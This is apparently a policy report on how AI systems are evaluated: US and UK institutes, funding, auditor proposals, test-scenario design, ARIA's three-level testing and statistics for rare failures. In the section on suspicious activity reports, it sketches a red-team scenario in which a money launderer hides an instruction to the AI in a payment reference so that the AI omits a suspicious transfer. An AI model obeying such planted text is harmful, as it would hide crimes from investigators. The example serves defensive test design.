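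Open calls tend to favour people with time to reply. A firm that sells AI testing has staff who can fill in a questionnaire, and it benefits if public money goes to its customers' problems. A nurse who has to work around a tool's mistakes may never hear of the call. Crick also notes that NPL's list of sectors had no category for media, the creative industries, sport or culture, so people in those fields had to choose "Other". NPL makes the final decision, and its contract already requires a focus on highly capable systems. If NPL publishes a summary of the responses with its first list of projects, readers can judge how much the consultation influenced the choice of projects.

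### What evaluators need from AI companies

An evaluator needs access to a model, permission to run tests that ordinary users may not, and freedom to publish the results. Who grants these depends mainly on how the developer released the model.

| | Model anyone can download | Model offered only as an online service | Unreleased model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The evaluator downloads it | The evaluator opens an account, which the developer can close | The developer must agree |
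| Permission to attack it | Usually comes with the licence | The terms of service may forbid it unless the developer waives them | Part of the agreement |
| Freedom to publish | The evaluator decides | The evaluator decides, within the terms of service | Part of the agreement, which may require confidentiality |

In May 2026, the Commerce Department took down web pages about CAISI's voluntary testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft and did not explain why, according to Transformer. CAISI continued testing, but outsiders had a harder time finding out which companies had agreed to what.

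The UK AI Security Institute also depends on voluntary access, and the public record suggests that it has found more vulnerabilities with it than CAISI has. Transformer found that OpenAI, in its published report on GPT-5.6, and Anthropic, in its reporting on Mythos and Fable, each credited the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. CAISI shares its results confidentially, so it may have found flaws that the companies did not credit. If the difference is real, resources would help to explain it, since the British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff.

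Developers have a reason to give skilled testers access, because the testers find flaws that the developers can fix before attackers find them. But a developer can end that access, which gives testers a reason to avoid upsetting the company.

A company's owner can also have influence inside the government. In early 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI signed an agreement to work with the US institute while DOGE, the cost-cutting effort Musk led, was threatening the institute's future. Axios reported wider concern about conflicts of interest in Musk's dealings with the government. Even if nobody asked for lenient treatment, an employee who feared dismissal might have hesitated to write a harsh report on an xAI model.

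#### Testing without seeing the data

Software may solve part of the access problem. NIST's *Announcement* (2026) describes a cooperative research and development agreement between CAISI and OpenMined, a non-profit that makes open-source tools for computing on data held by different organisations. CAISI and OpenMined will study how to evaluate AI when the data, the model or the benchmark must stay confidential.

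If a hospital will not let patient records leave its computers and a vendor will not hand over its summary tool, an evaluator could in principle arrange for a test to run without seeing the records or the tool, and receive only the scores. This would make it easier to test AI on real cases. But the evaluator could not read the summaries to find out why the tool failed, and outsiders could not check whether the test cases were sound. The hospital and the vendor would still have to agree to take part and to let the evaluator publish.

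#### A review with secret standards

The US government's new cybersecurity review of frontier models keeps the tests secret. Under an order Trump signed on 2 June 2026, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency will develop a classified way to measure how well models can carry out cyberattacks. Developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the NSA decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

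The White House's classified cybersecurity review for frontier AI models is voluntary. White House officials discussed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia but announced no agreements, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The article suggests that the government's leverage over companies could still make the review a standard in practice.

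Keeping a test of hacking skill secret has clear benefits. Attackers could learn from a published version, and developers could train their models on the answers, deliberately or by accident. But secrecy also prevents independent researchers from checking whether the test measures hacking skill. A developer whose model fails may not be able to tell whether the model or the test is at fault.

CAISI's mandate covers unclassified evaluations of some of the same risks. These evaluations could serve as a partial check on the secret ones if the administration lets CAISI publish them.

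### Researchers with ties to AI companies

AIMSEC's links with AI companies are public. Its news page includes a 2025 interview with Zico Kolter, an affiliated professor, about his seat on OpenAI's board. A company director has a legal duty to the company. In October 2026, the centre and Microsoft Research brought together 120 people from universities, companies, government and civil society to define shared standards for evaluating AI agents. Microsoft sells agents that such standards would cover. Both links give readers a reason to ask how AIMSEC handles conflicts of interest, though neither shows that it has biased a test.

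The US government's general grant rules require recipients to disclose potential conflicts of interest to the funding agency in writing. NIST can then act on them, but a hospital reading an AIMSEC paper would not normally see the disclosure. A university could hardly meet MITRE's stricter standard of no organisational conflicts, because many of its professors advise companies or receive research money from them.

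The case for tolerating such ties is that the people who know most about frontier models have often worked for the companies that build them. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, previously led research at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. Microsoft's engineers have seen agents fail in ways that a professor without access to them might never think to test.

A ban on past ties would exclude such people. In April 2026 the White House removed one of them, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he became head of CAISI. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, which is a different objection from a conflict of interest.

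A narrower rule would keep the researchers' expertise and remove most of the risk. Researchers could help design a test but take no part in scoring models from a company that pays them, and they could disclose the tie in the paper.

### Money and time

Morris reports in *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment* that Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. Three people led CAISI within a few months. A method can easily take longer than that to develop, and often takes longer than a research award lasts. Congress required the AI RMF in its 2020 legislation on AI, and NIST published it in 2023, after three workshops and public comments on two drafts.

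AIMSEC introduced MARS, its testing environment, on 28 September 2026, three days before the centre's award was due to end. Such software needs repairs and updates once people start using it, and much of the cost therefore comes later. The centre was still active three weeks after the award's original end date, when the workshop with Microsoft Research took place, but this does not show who was funding it.

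Short awards let an agency drop a project that is going badly, and they reduce the risk of paying for years for a test that better models have made useless. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, expects CAISI's tests to last many years before they need major updates, which would let CAISI hire more engineers at the start and fewer later. That expectation seems optimistic for tests of hacking skill, which models may soon pass. It is more plausible for a test of omissions in patient summaries, because what doctors need to know about a patient changes slowly.

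#### The budget

According to *NIST Receives $55 Million for AI Safety Standards and Research* (Almeida, 2026), NIST received $55 million for AI in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. Up to $10 million of that was for CAISI, and the other $45 million was for AI research. CAISI could also use a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, so it had about $15 million to spend in the year.

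IFP puts the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so $15 million would pay for 43 people and leave nothing for computing. It estimates that CAISI would need $26 million a year for a minimal version of its work and $84 million for all its tasks under the Action Plan. IFP is campaigning for a larger budget, though it publishes its calculations. Kratsios told Congress in January 2026 that CAISI could "benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026), and the White House asked for $27 million for the following fiscal year.

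#### The bill to put CAISI into law

Because no law sets out CAISI's present duties, an administration can change them or close the centre without asking Congress. A bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, would make the centre permanent, and the House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal year 2027 to 2032. The bill would also rename the centre again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

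The $20 million is less than the White House requested and IFP's minimum. Obernolte called it insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know the right amount. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire. According to Transformer, House rules prevented a higher figure at that stage. An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

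The committee's vote is the bill's latest known step. In September, *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* (St. George, 2026) reported that Congress did not expect to vote on AI regulation soon.

If passed, the bill would make CAISI harder to close and might help it recruit. It would do less to make CAISI independent of AI companies, because it largely writes the centre's existing work into law, and that work relies on voluntary agreements. The bill does call for a study of whether CAISI needs more powers and whether it should leave NIST.

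### A proposed clearinghouse for AI auditors

Another proposal would leave most testing to private auditors but change who chooses them. If the maker of a summary tool hires its own tester, a tester who reports many omissions risks losing the next contract. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body to stand between the two. It would work roughly as follows:

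1. The clearinghouse accredits auditing firms that meet minimum standards, and the government oversees them.
2. AI developers that choose to take part pay fees, which fund the audits and help new auditing firms to enter the market.
3. The clearinghouse, instead of the developer, assigns an auditor to each audit.

The Federation compares AI with cars, aircraft and medicines, whose makers cannot simply certify their own products. It prefers private auditors under public supervision to testing by an independent agency, because it expects recent Supreme Court decisions to weaken such agencies. One of those decisions, *Loper Bright*, ended the courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear law.

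CAISI's tests of DeepSeek's models are an exception to the proposal's statement that safety claims about AI rest "entirely" on evaluations by companies or testers they select. The statement is more accurate for unreleased models.

The design also has weaknesses. Joining is optional, so the developers with most to hide can stay out unless large buyers or insurers insist on an audit. The clearinghouse would be a federal body, so a president who can redirect CAISI could probably pressure it too. Private firms would carry out the audits, which gives politicians less direct influence over the results, but whoever controls accreditation can still decide which firms get work.

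Accreditation also requires some agreement on what makes a good test, and the gaps Bean and colleagues found in published benchmarks suggest there is little. If an accredited auditor used a poor test, the misleading score would have official backing, so the clearinghouse would depend on centres like AIMSEC and NPL for sound methods.

A related proposal in Congress, the draft Great American AI Act by Obernolte and the Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan, would have CAISI license organisations that audit AI models. Frontier developers would have to hire a licensed auditor, so they could not opt out, but they would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. Most Democrats opposed the draft's limits on state AI laws, and Transformer judged that their opposition had all but ended its chances in the current Congress.

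## Turning a real use of AI into a test

An auditor has to decide which tasks to give an AI system, who should use it during the test and what counts as a failure. If those choices don't match the buyer's situation, even a careful test won't measure what the buyer needs to know. Directors of an international network of AI testing bodies discussed this problem in San Diego in December 2025. According to Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models*, they stressed that a test must fit the setting in which people will use the system, including its field, purpose and audience.

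### AIMSEC's four phases

AIMSEC's *Our Approach* divides an evaluation into system scoping, model testing, red teaming and field testing. A hospital that wants an AI tool to summarise patient notes could go through them as follows.

Scoping starts from the hospital's reason for wanting the tool. The evaluators set the goals and the requirements for the model, and identify the data and analyses they will need and the features of the setting that matter. The resulting plan might be to count omissions in summaries for emergency doctors. If nobody from the emergency department helps write the plan, the team may define a good summary by what doctors on other wards need, and the mistake will affect every later phase.

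Model testing uses existing data, such as past patients' records, to decide whether the model is worth testing further. Old records can reveal omissions, but they can't show how doctors will react to the summaries. A doctor might catch most of the mistakes or, like some of the residents at NYU Langone, leave them in.

For red teaming, the hospital brings in technical experts and doctors to attack the model and the assumptions behind it. They list the failures they find and the inputs that caused them. The list does not show how often ordinary users will encounter those failures, and a short list may only mean that the team ran out of time or ideas.

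Field testing uses repeated pilots and operational trials to study how the whole system affects its users and their community. A pilot lasting a few months will probably miss rare failures and slow changes, such as doctors losing the habit of reading the full record. Without a comparison group, a hospital also can't tell whether the AI tool or something else, such as a new rota, saved its doctors time.

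#### Testing earlier in development

AIMSEC calls its approach "shifting left" because it moves testing towards the start of a project. Developers are under constant pressure to update their algorithms, computing systems and training data, so the results of a single test at the end soon go out of date. Developers who work with evaluators from the beginning can design a system that is easy to test, and can gather evidence about it as they build the model.

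The vendor could, for example, make the summary tool record which sentence of the patient's notes each statement came from. A tester could then check a summary in minutes and repeat the check whenever the vendor changed the model. Adding this feature after launch might mean rebuilding much of the tool.

AIMSEC gives no figures for how much time or money this saves. With early involvement, developers who know the test from the start can tune the system to pass it, so evaluators would need to keep some test cases hidden. A hospital that buys a finished product has missed the design stage, but it can still ask the vendor for the evidence.

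### From a bank's use of AI to a test scenario

Scoping requires a precise description of how people will use the AI. *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (Choong, Greene and colleagues, 2026) proposes a repeatable way to write one. Two of the researchers work at NIST and seven at Carnegie Mellon, and the paper lists AIMSEC's NIST award number.

Choong and colleagues start from the complaint that many comparisons of AI systems are "apples-to-oranges". If one vendor tests its tool on simple cases and another on hard ones, a buyer learns little from comparing the scores. They define a use case as a broad application of AI to a business need, and a scenario as a specific example of a use case, detailed enough to test. They want evaluators to publish their scenarios and explain how they chose them, but leave open how similar two scenarios must be for the results to be comparable.

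#### Collecting the use cases

The researchers wrote a one-page worksheet with six elements: the use case, the sector, the users, the intended outcomes, the expected impacts (good and bad) and the measures of success. The users element also covers people who don't use the system themselves but are affected by it, such as loan applicants. The team tested the worksheet with experts in health care, online content moderation and intelligence analysis before taking it to the financial sector.

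There they interviewed 17 experts from organisations including some of the largest US financial institutions and a cybersecurity non-profit. The experts received the worksheet in advance. Two researchers then met by video for about an hour with two to four people from each organisation and asked for their "top" uses of AI, excluding anything proprietary. The researchers deliberately didn't define "top", and the experts mostly chose uses that could save a lot of time or effort.

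The interviews produced six use cases: defending against cyberattacks, helping software developers, bringing together information on financial crimes, filing suspicious activity reports, writing credit memos and supporting call centre staff. None puts the AI in direct contact with customers. Several experts called their industry "risk averse" and said it "can't get it wrong" with customers, so they may have avoided riskier uses or preferred not to discuss them. The experts came mainly from large organisations. Some pointed out that smaller banks depend more on vendors, which could give those banks different questions to ask.

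#### Expanding six use cases into 107 scenarios

The team used Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, to write the scenarios in three steps:

1. The model wrote titles and one-sentence descriptions from the name of the use case, the sector and the impacts that the experts had described.
2. For each approved title, it added the direct and indirect users, intended outcomes, benefits, risks and measures of success. The researchers gave it the risk categories in NIST's guidance on generative AI so that it would cover risks consistently.
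3. It wrote a short story about someone using the system, and an objective for the evaluators. The researchers chose red teaming as the example, but the method also allows objectives for field tests.

Two members of the team checked all the scenarios by hand, and the researchers adjusted the prompts when the output was inconsistent. They put a check after every step because a mistake in a title would otherwise spread to the whole scenario.

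#### One use case, step by step

US banks must send the government a suspicious activity report (SAR) when they suspect, for example, that a customer is laundering money. An analyst gathers the evidence and writes an account of what happened. An AI draft of that account can leave out something important that was in the file, which is similar to the hospital's problem.

The use case, title and description in the table follow Choong and colleagues. The other entries are illustrations, because the paper gives those elements for only two cyber defence scenarios.

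| Stage | Element | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Interview | Use case | Filing suspicious activity reports |
| Step 1 | Title | Narrative generation assistance |
| | Description | AI helps to write the account in a report from the case data |
| Step 2 | Direct users | Analysts in the bank's compliance team |
| | Indirect users | Customers named in the report, and the investigators who read it |
| | Intended outcome | The bank files a complete report on time |
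| | Benefit | Analysts spend less time writing |
| | Risk | The draft leaves out a transfer or invents one |
| | Measures | Missing transfers per draft, and minutes of editing |
| Step 3 | Story | An analyst has a file of 40 transfers among three accounts and a deadline that afternoon. The analyst asks for a draft, skims it and files it. |
| | Objective | Make the AI omit a suspicious transfer in a way that the analyst is unlikely to notice |

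Choong and colleagues also provide a rubric for judging whether a scenario is ready to use. Its eight categories include the completeness of the story, the quality of the objective and the assumptions about the attacker. A reviewer of the SAR scenario might ask who would want the transfer left out and what that person could control. A money launderer can't edit the bank's files but can write payment references, and might hide an instruction to the AI in one. The reviewer could therefore limit the red team to text that a customer can enter, which would make the test more realistic than letting the attacker change anything.

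For a field test, the bank would replace the objective. It might give analysts old case files, let some of the analysts use the AI, and count the transfers missing from the reports they were ready to file.

#### How far to trust the scenarios

After the team had finished, other financial experts, whom the US Treasury helped to find, reviewed the use cases and scenarios. Industry experts therefore took part at the start and end of the process. The paper does not report how many scenarios the reviewers changed or rejected, so it is hard to judge how much correction the model's output needed. The team has not yet formally tested the rubric with experts.

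The total of 107 also slightly overstates the number of distinct scenarios, because some overlap. Spotting threats from employees appears under both cyber defence and financial crime. Improving suspicious activity reports (SARs) appears under financial crime, although filing them is a separate use case. A language model can quickly produce many plausible variations, but it may miss unusual failures that only a bank's staff have seen.

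Choong and colleagues acknowledge that the risks come mainly from one NIST document and that they found no comparable list of benefits. They also point out that banks seldom learn whether a SAR helped the police. Even with better scenarios, a test can therefore show that a draft contains every transfer, but not that the report helped.

The paper doesn't report a test of any AI system. A bank that adopts one of the scenarios still has to assemble the case files, write the scoring rules and recruit testers. Choong and colleagues plan to turn the scenarios into measures and repeat the process in other sectors such as manufacturing.

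### Three kinds of test on the same application

NIST's ARIA programme went further and tested applications at three levels. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot for up to three tasks. The chatbots had to discuss a television series without giving away the plot, plan meals that fit a person's diet, or plan a trip.

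The tasks stand in for more serious ones. According to NIST (2025), a plot twist represents private or dangerous information, the meal planner represents risks from personalisation, such as harmful bias, and the trip planner represents the risk of confident falsehoods. This avoids exposing testers to harmful material. But NIST would need further evidence to show that a chatbot that doesn't reveal the ending of a series would also protect a patient's record.

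In model testing, an engineer typically ran a fixed script. The meal planner, for example, received requests for a Fourth of July barbecue for a vegetarian, for eight people, for under $50 and for someone with coeliac disease. Red teamers tried to make the chatbots break their rules, either by revealing forbidden content or by refusing permitted content. Field testers used the chatbots to get information they might want, for as long as they liked, and then filled in a questionnaire.

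Experts also read the conversations and marked problems, and their judgments varied with the procedure. In the annotations that NIST calls non-calibrated, 185 of 630 definite answers (29%) recorded a broken rule, compared with 49 of 267 (18%) in the calibrated ones, though the two sets may not cover the same conversations.

*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports results for three of the applications, using feedback from 51 red teamers and 19 field testers. Scores run from 0 to 10, and higher scores mean more risk that the application is invalid or unreliable. Each column covers a different application and task, so scores are only comparable within a column.

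| Level | Question | Trip planner | TV guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | Does it have the required abilities and safeguards? | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | Can someone make it break its rules? | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | What happens to people in regular use? | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |

The TV guide did well on the script but worst with field testers, who often found its answers unhelpful or incomplete. The meal planner did badly on the script but much better with people. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that its users may have missed mistakes that the experts noticed, that the model may handle isolated scripted requests poorly, or that the script may not resemble real meal planning. The data don't show which explanation is right, and the script produced only a small sample.

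The meal planner's results also raise a problem for AIMSEC's sequence, in which model testing helps to decide whether to test a system further. A buyer who followed it might have rejected the meal planner before learning that users had a better experience. Rejecting it would have been right if the users had missed its mistakes. Running all three levels of testing costs more, but it can reveal when their results conflict.

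### Combining unlike results in a measurement tree

A buyer with dozens of ratings from experts and users needs a way to summarise them. Mark Przybocki, a division chief at NIST, says in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that a single number is often not enough for complex AI systems. Greenberg and colleagues propose a measurement tree, which shows the parts along with the total.

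Each data point is a leaf of the tree. The evaluators group the leaves by the property each leaf is meant to measure and choose a rule for summarising each group, such as the mean or the maximum. They then group and summarise those results in the same way until they reach one value at the root.

Greenberg and colleagues illustrate this with the four data points 1, 3, 2 and 2. Suppose that the 1 and the 3 are experts' risk scores for a hospital's summary tool and that the two 2s come from doctors' questionnaires. Taking the mean at each step gives both groups, and the tool overall, a score of 2. Taking the maximum at each step gives 3 for the experts' group, 2 for the doctors' group and 3 for the tool overall.

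The grouping matters too. If the evaluators put the 1 in a group by itself and the other three scores together, and again use means, the total becomes

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{3+2+2}{3}\right)=\frac{5}{3}\approx 1.67$$

The 1 now has a weight of one half, while each of the other scores has a weight of one sixth. These weights followed from a decision about which scores belong together, and nobody chose them directly.

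#### Who should choose the weights?

ARIA's pilot used trees to calculate an overall score, the Contextual Robustness Index, and took the maximum of the three levels. The meal planner therefore scored 6.30, entirely because of the script. The mean would have been 4.16.

Using the maximum makes sense because averaging can hide a serious failure behind two good results. But the total then depends on whichever level looks worst, which may simply be the one with the least reliable data. The developer of the meal planner could also have made field testers much happier without changing the total.

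Choosing the weights requires a judgment about harm that more data will not settle. Someone has to decide whether a missing allergy is ten or a hundred times as bad as a confusing sentence, and a children's hospital might decide differently from a skin clinic. NIST plans to explore weighting, and Przybocki says later versions will let agencies and industries adjust the scores to the risks they accept. Two hospitals with different weights could not compare their total scores, but they could still compare individual measures, such as omissions per summary.

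Greenberg and colleagues also define a way to compare trees without adding weights. If two trees have the same structure and rules, one counts as at least as risky as the other only when its score is at least as high at every point. A tool with fewer omissions than its rival but more complaints from doctors is therefore neither better nor worse overall. This gives the buyer no winner, but it prevents a hidden choice of weights from deciding the purchase.

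The pilot's trees have no margins of error, so Greenberg and colleagues advise against using them to rank models. The trees also require evidence from people, which is expensive to collect, and experts have to agree on their structure. NIST is now trying to help others run such tests. It published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual* in September 2026 and was also taking comments at the time on TEVV-Athlon, a separate draft framework (NIST, 2026).

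### Choosing a model the organisation can afford

A good score isn't enough to decide which model to buy. In *ML Compass*, Digalakis, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) study how organisations should choose a model when usefulness, cost and compliance all matter. They argue that leaderboards, which rank models by capability, do not translate directly into deployment decisions.

Suppose a hospital has $60,000 a year to spend and a rule that patient records must stay on its own computers. Model A leaves out an average of two important facts per summary and costs $90,000. Model B leaves out three, costs $50,000 and can run in the hospital. Model C leaves out 2.5 and costs $40,000, but runs only on the vendor's computers. A leaderboard would rank A first, but the hospital cannot afford it. The privacy rule excludes C, so B is the only candidate even though it leaves out the most facts.

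Setting out the choice like this also shows the effect of each restriction. Because of the privacy rule, the hospital pays $10,000 more for a tool that omits half a fact more per summary. It might decide that privacy is worth this, or look for a safe way to use C. If even B's summaries are too incomplete, it should buy none of the three.

Another way to deal with a small budget is to improve a cheaper model. *Closing Reasoning Gaps in Clinical Agents with Differential Reasoning Learning* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this, developed by researchers from Cornell, Indiana University and Carnegie Mellon, among others. CMU AIMSEC's figure comes from this work: a small model can reach up to 86% of a large model's performance on clinical tasks. If the large model got 80 tasks in 100 right, a small model at 86% of that would get about 69. That is the best case, and the hospital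 would have to check whether the 11 extra failures were tolerable.

The figure describes performance on clinical tasks, not what happened to patients after a hospital adopted the smaller model. Choong and colleagues collected real uses of AI but tested no system, and ARIA's field testers did set tasks for NIST. None of these results come from an organisation using an AI system in its daily work.

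### Studying deployment itself

Two of ARIA's designers, Reva Schwartz and Gabriella Waters, are trying to study AI in conditions closer to daily use through the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University. Their paper *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) treats the introduction of AI into an organisation as an intervention whose effects researchers should study, much as health researchers monitor a drug after its approval. It compares a benchmark to a laboratory result and a local pilot to a doctor's report on one case, and argues that AI evaluation lacks something like epidemiology, which follows effects across many people and places.

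They cite a field study of generative AI at work to show what a benchmark can miss. Employees in the study juggled several AI-assisted tasks at once, took on a wider range of work and found their days more intense and fragmented. An organisation that looked only at the tools' capabilities might have expected them to free up time. The evidence comes from real deployment, but one study can't show how common the pattern is.

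Schwartz and Waters think such differences arise largely because people phrase requests, interpret answers and work around problems differently. Waters calls this variation "user entropy". Model developers tend to treat it as noise, but FRAME is meant to measure it.

FRAME plans to run each scenario in two ways. Thousands of people, working remotely, will carry out a task with a commercial AI system and describe what they did, including when they ignored the system or gave up. A program will run the same scenario in scripted chatbot sessions. Human graders and a language model will then classify the results using the same rubric. Organisations that sponsor the tests will receive indicators such as how much work people had to redo and whether the system served speakers of different languages and dialects equally well.

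A transport company, for instance, might want AI to plan routes, handle unusual cases and message customers. The AI might manage all three in the scripted sessions. But if the human participants often had to correct its decisions about unusual cases, the company would have a reason to keep dispatchers in charge of those.

#### Are field studies too slow and expensive?

Field studies require recruitment, ethical review and people's time. In their design for ARIA, Schwartz and colleagues described gathering detailed information about context as "slow" and hard to scale. AI products also change quickly, so if a hospital observes doctors for 90 days, the vendor may replace the model before the results are ready.

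Under FRAME, organisations would share participants, scenarios and software instead of each finding or building its own, and language models would do some of the grading. This could well reduce the cost of each study. But in March 2026 FRAME was still developing this infrastructure, and Schwartz and Waters gave no costs or completion times to show how much money or time this saves.

The shared approach is also somewhat less realistic. FRAME replaces high-stakes work with substitute tasks to keep participants safe, so a participant who accepts a bad answer loses very little. A doctor who does the same could harm a patient, and may check more carefully for that reason, or less carefully when tired at the end of a long shift. A remote panel would help a hospital find likely problems, but the hospital would still need to observe its own staff.

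A slow study can be worth the money when a mistake would be serious or hard to reverse. For a tool that suggests titles for internal memos, a scripted test and a feedback button may be enough. FRAME's paired tests could help organisations decide which tasks need the slower study. If scripted sessions and human participants gave similar results for a kind of task over several studies, organisations could rely more on the cheaper scripted test for that task and save field studies for tasks where the results differ.

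## Statistical methods for rare failures and long conversations

A hospital that has chosen a test for an AI system still has to decide how many cases to run and how far to trust the result. A score alone, such as 98% correct, isn't enough to decide either, and it doesn't show how often the system would fail in a million uses or whether it gets worse during a long conversation.

### The margin of error on a pass rate

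If a system passes a share *p̂* of *n* independent test cases, the standard error of that share is

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

The standard error measures how much the share would typically vary if testers repeated the test with new cases of the same kind. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the result.

In the ten-week hospital trial, 25 of 100 AI summaries had omissions. The standard error is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 100), or 4.3 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 16.5% to 33.5%. An exact method, which allows an asymmetrical interval, gives 17% to 35%. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the hospital needs four times as many summaries to halve the interval. If the share of omissions stayed at 25%, it would take about 290 summaries for the interval to exclude the hospital's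 limit of 20%.

The formula treats the test cases as a random draw from a much larger set. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows how to adjust the formula when cases are related. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, so a model that misreads one passage may get several questions wrong. For an Anthropic model, the standard error on DROP was 0.44 points with the simple formula and 1.34 with Miller's adjustment for shared passages. A hospital that tests ten notes from each of 50 patients may likewise learn little more than it would from one note from each.

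A hospital comparing two summarisation tools should run both on the same records. If each tool's omission rate has a standard error of 4.3 points, the difference between the rates has a standard error of 6.1 points when the tools summarise different records. When they summarise the same records, their results tend to be correlated, because some records are hard for both tools and others are easy for both. If the correlation is 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls to 4.3 points without the hospital having to review more summaries.

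Testers can also ask a model the same question several times and average the scores, since its answers often vary. This helps less than adding new questions. In an example from Miller, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Compared with one answer per question, two answers reduce the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and four reduce it by half. More repeats can't reduce it by more than two thirds, because the rest of the variance comes from which questions were chosen.

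A developer can make any of these intervals misleading by tuning the system on the test. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the score of the version that did best may then be a poor guide to its performance on fresh data. A developer who tries 20 equally good prompts on the same 100 cases will tend to report the one that scored highest by chance. With a standard error of 4.3 points, the reported score could be too high by as much as 8 points on average, depending on how similar the prompts' results are. Testing the chosen prompt on new cases avoids the problem.

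Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that the usual confidence intervals are typically much too narrow when a test has fewer than a few hundred cases, and they recommend other methods. When a system passes every case, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the system could never fail.

### When a test finds no failures

Let *p* be the system's true failure rate. The chance that *n* independent trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, testers set that chance to 5%:

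$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx -3$$

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Under the rule of three, if a system completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. After 100 summaries without a failure, the limit is about 3%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, testers need about 300,000 trials without a failure. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000 or higher, they would see such a run at most 5% of the time.

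Drug researchers use the same rule for side effects that were not seen in a clinical trial. It first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30. For 99% confidence, 4.6 replaces the 3, which raises the number of trials needed to about 460,000.

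The result is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. A tool with no failures in 100 summaries might fail once in 50 uses or once in a million.

A system that meets the required failure rate can still fail the test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 200,000, half the maximum allowed, the chance of 300,000 trials without a failure is only 22%. At 1 in a million, it is 74%. A single failure raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of trials, so the testers would need about 474,000 trials in total with no second failure. They should decide in advance whether to allow this extension, because a team that keeps testing until the results look good will pass too many bad systems.

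The calculation also depends on several assumptions:

- The trials are independent. If the 300,000 summaries come from 3,000 patients, they may contain much less information than the total suggests.
- Testers draw the cases at random from those the system will meet in use. A clean run on routine admissions proves little about emergencies.
- The system doesn't change. If the vendor replaces the model, the count starts again.
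- The checkers notice every failure. If they miss half, the upper limit doubles.

The checking alone may make such a test impossible. If a clinician spends two minutes checking each summary, 300,000 summaries take 10,000 hours. This number of trials is practical only when a computer can mark the answers, and even then the tester has to pay for the model's output.

### Searching where failures cluster

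Failures often bunch together, and testers can use this to run fewer trials. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 simple questions in 136 families of four close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. But on average, they had only an 85.8% chance of answering all four variants in a family correctly four times each.

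If a model had a 3% chance of failing on each try, independently of the others, it would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The real figure is much higher because the failures were concentrated in some of the families. (The failure rates themselves say little about ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong.)

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses this pattern to estimate how often rare failures occur. "Five nines" means 99.999% success, or one failure in 100,000. All four researchers were at Carnegie Mellon, and NIST's award to AIMSEC funded one of them.

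The researchers started with nine word problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. By changing the names and numbers in each problem, they made about 100,000 versions. In one problem, a juggler has some golf balls and a fraction of them are blue. When the fraction was 2/7, the model gpt-oss-20b often got the multiplication wrong, and 82% of its failures on the problem came from versions with that fraction.

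#### The estimator

The method is importance sampling. Testers deliberately draw more of the inputs that seem likely to fail, then give each failure less weight to correct for the extra attention. If *P*(*z*) is the normal probability of drawing input *z*, *Q*(*z*) the new probability, and *f*(*z*) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure rate from *N* draws is

$$\frac{w(z_1)f(z_1)+\cdots+w(z_N)f(z_N)}{N},\qquad\text{where } w(z)=\frac{P(z)}{Q(z)}$$

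For example, a model might face 100,000 equally likely inputs, failing on 10% of the 1,000 that contain a particular fraction and never on the others. Its true failure rate would be 0.1%. A random sample of 10,000 inputs would contain about 10 failures, and the standard error would be 32% of the estimate.

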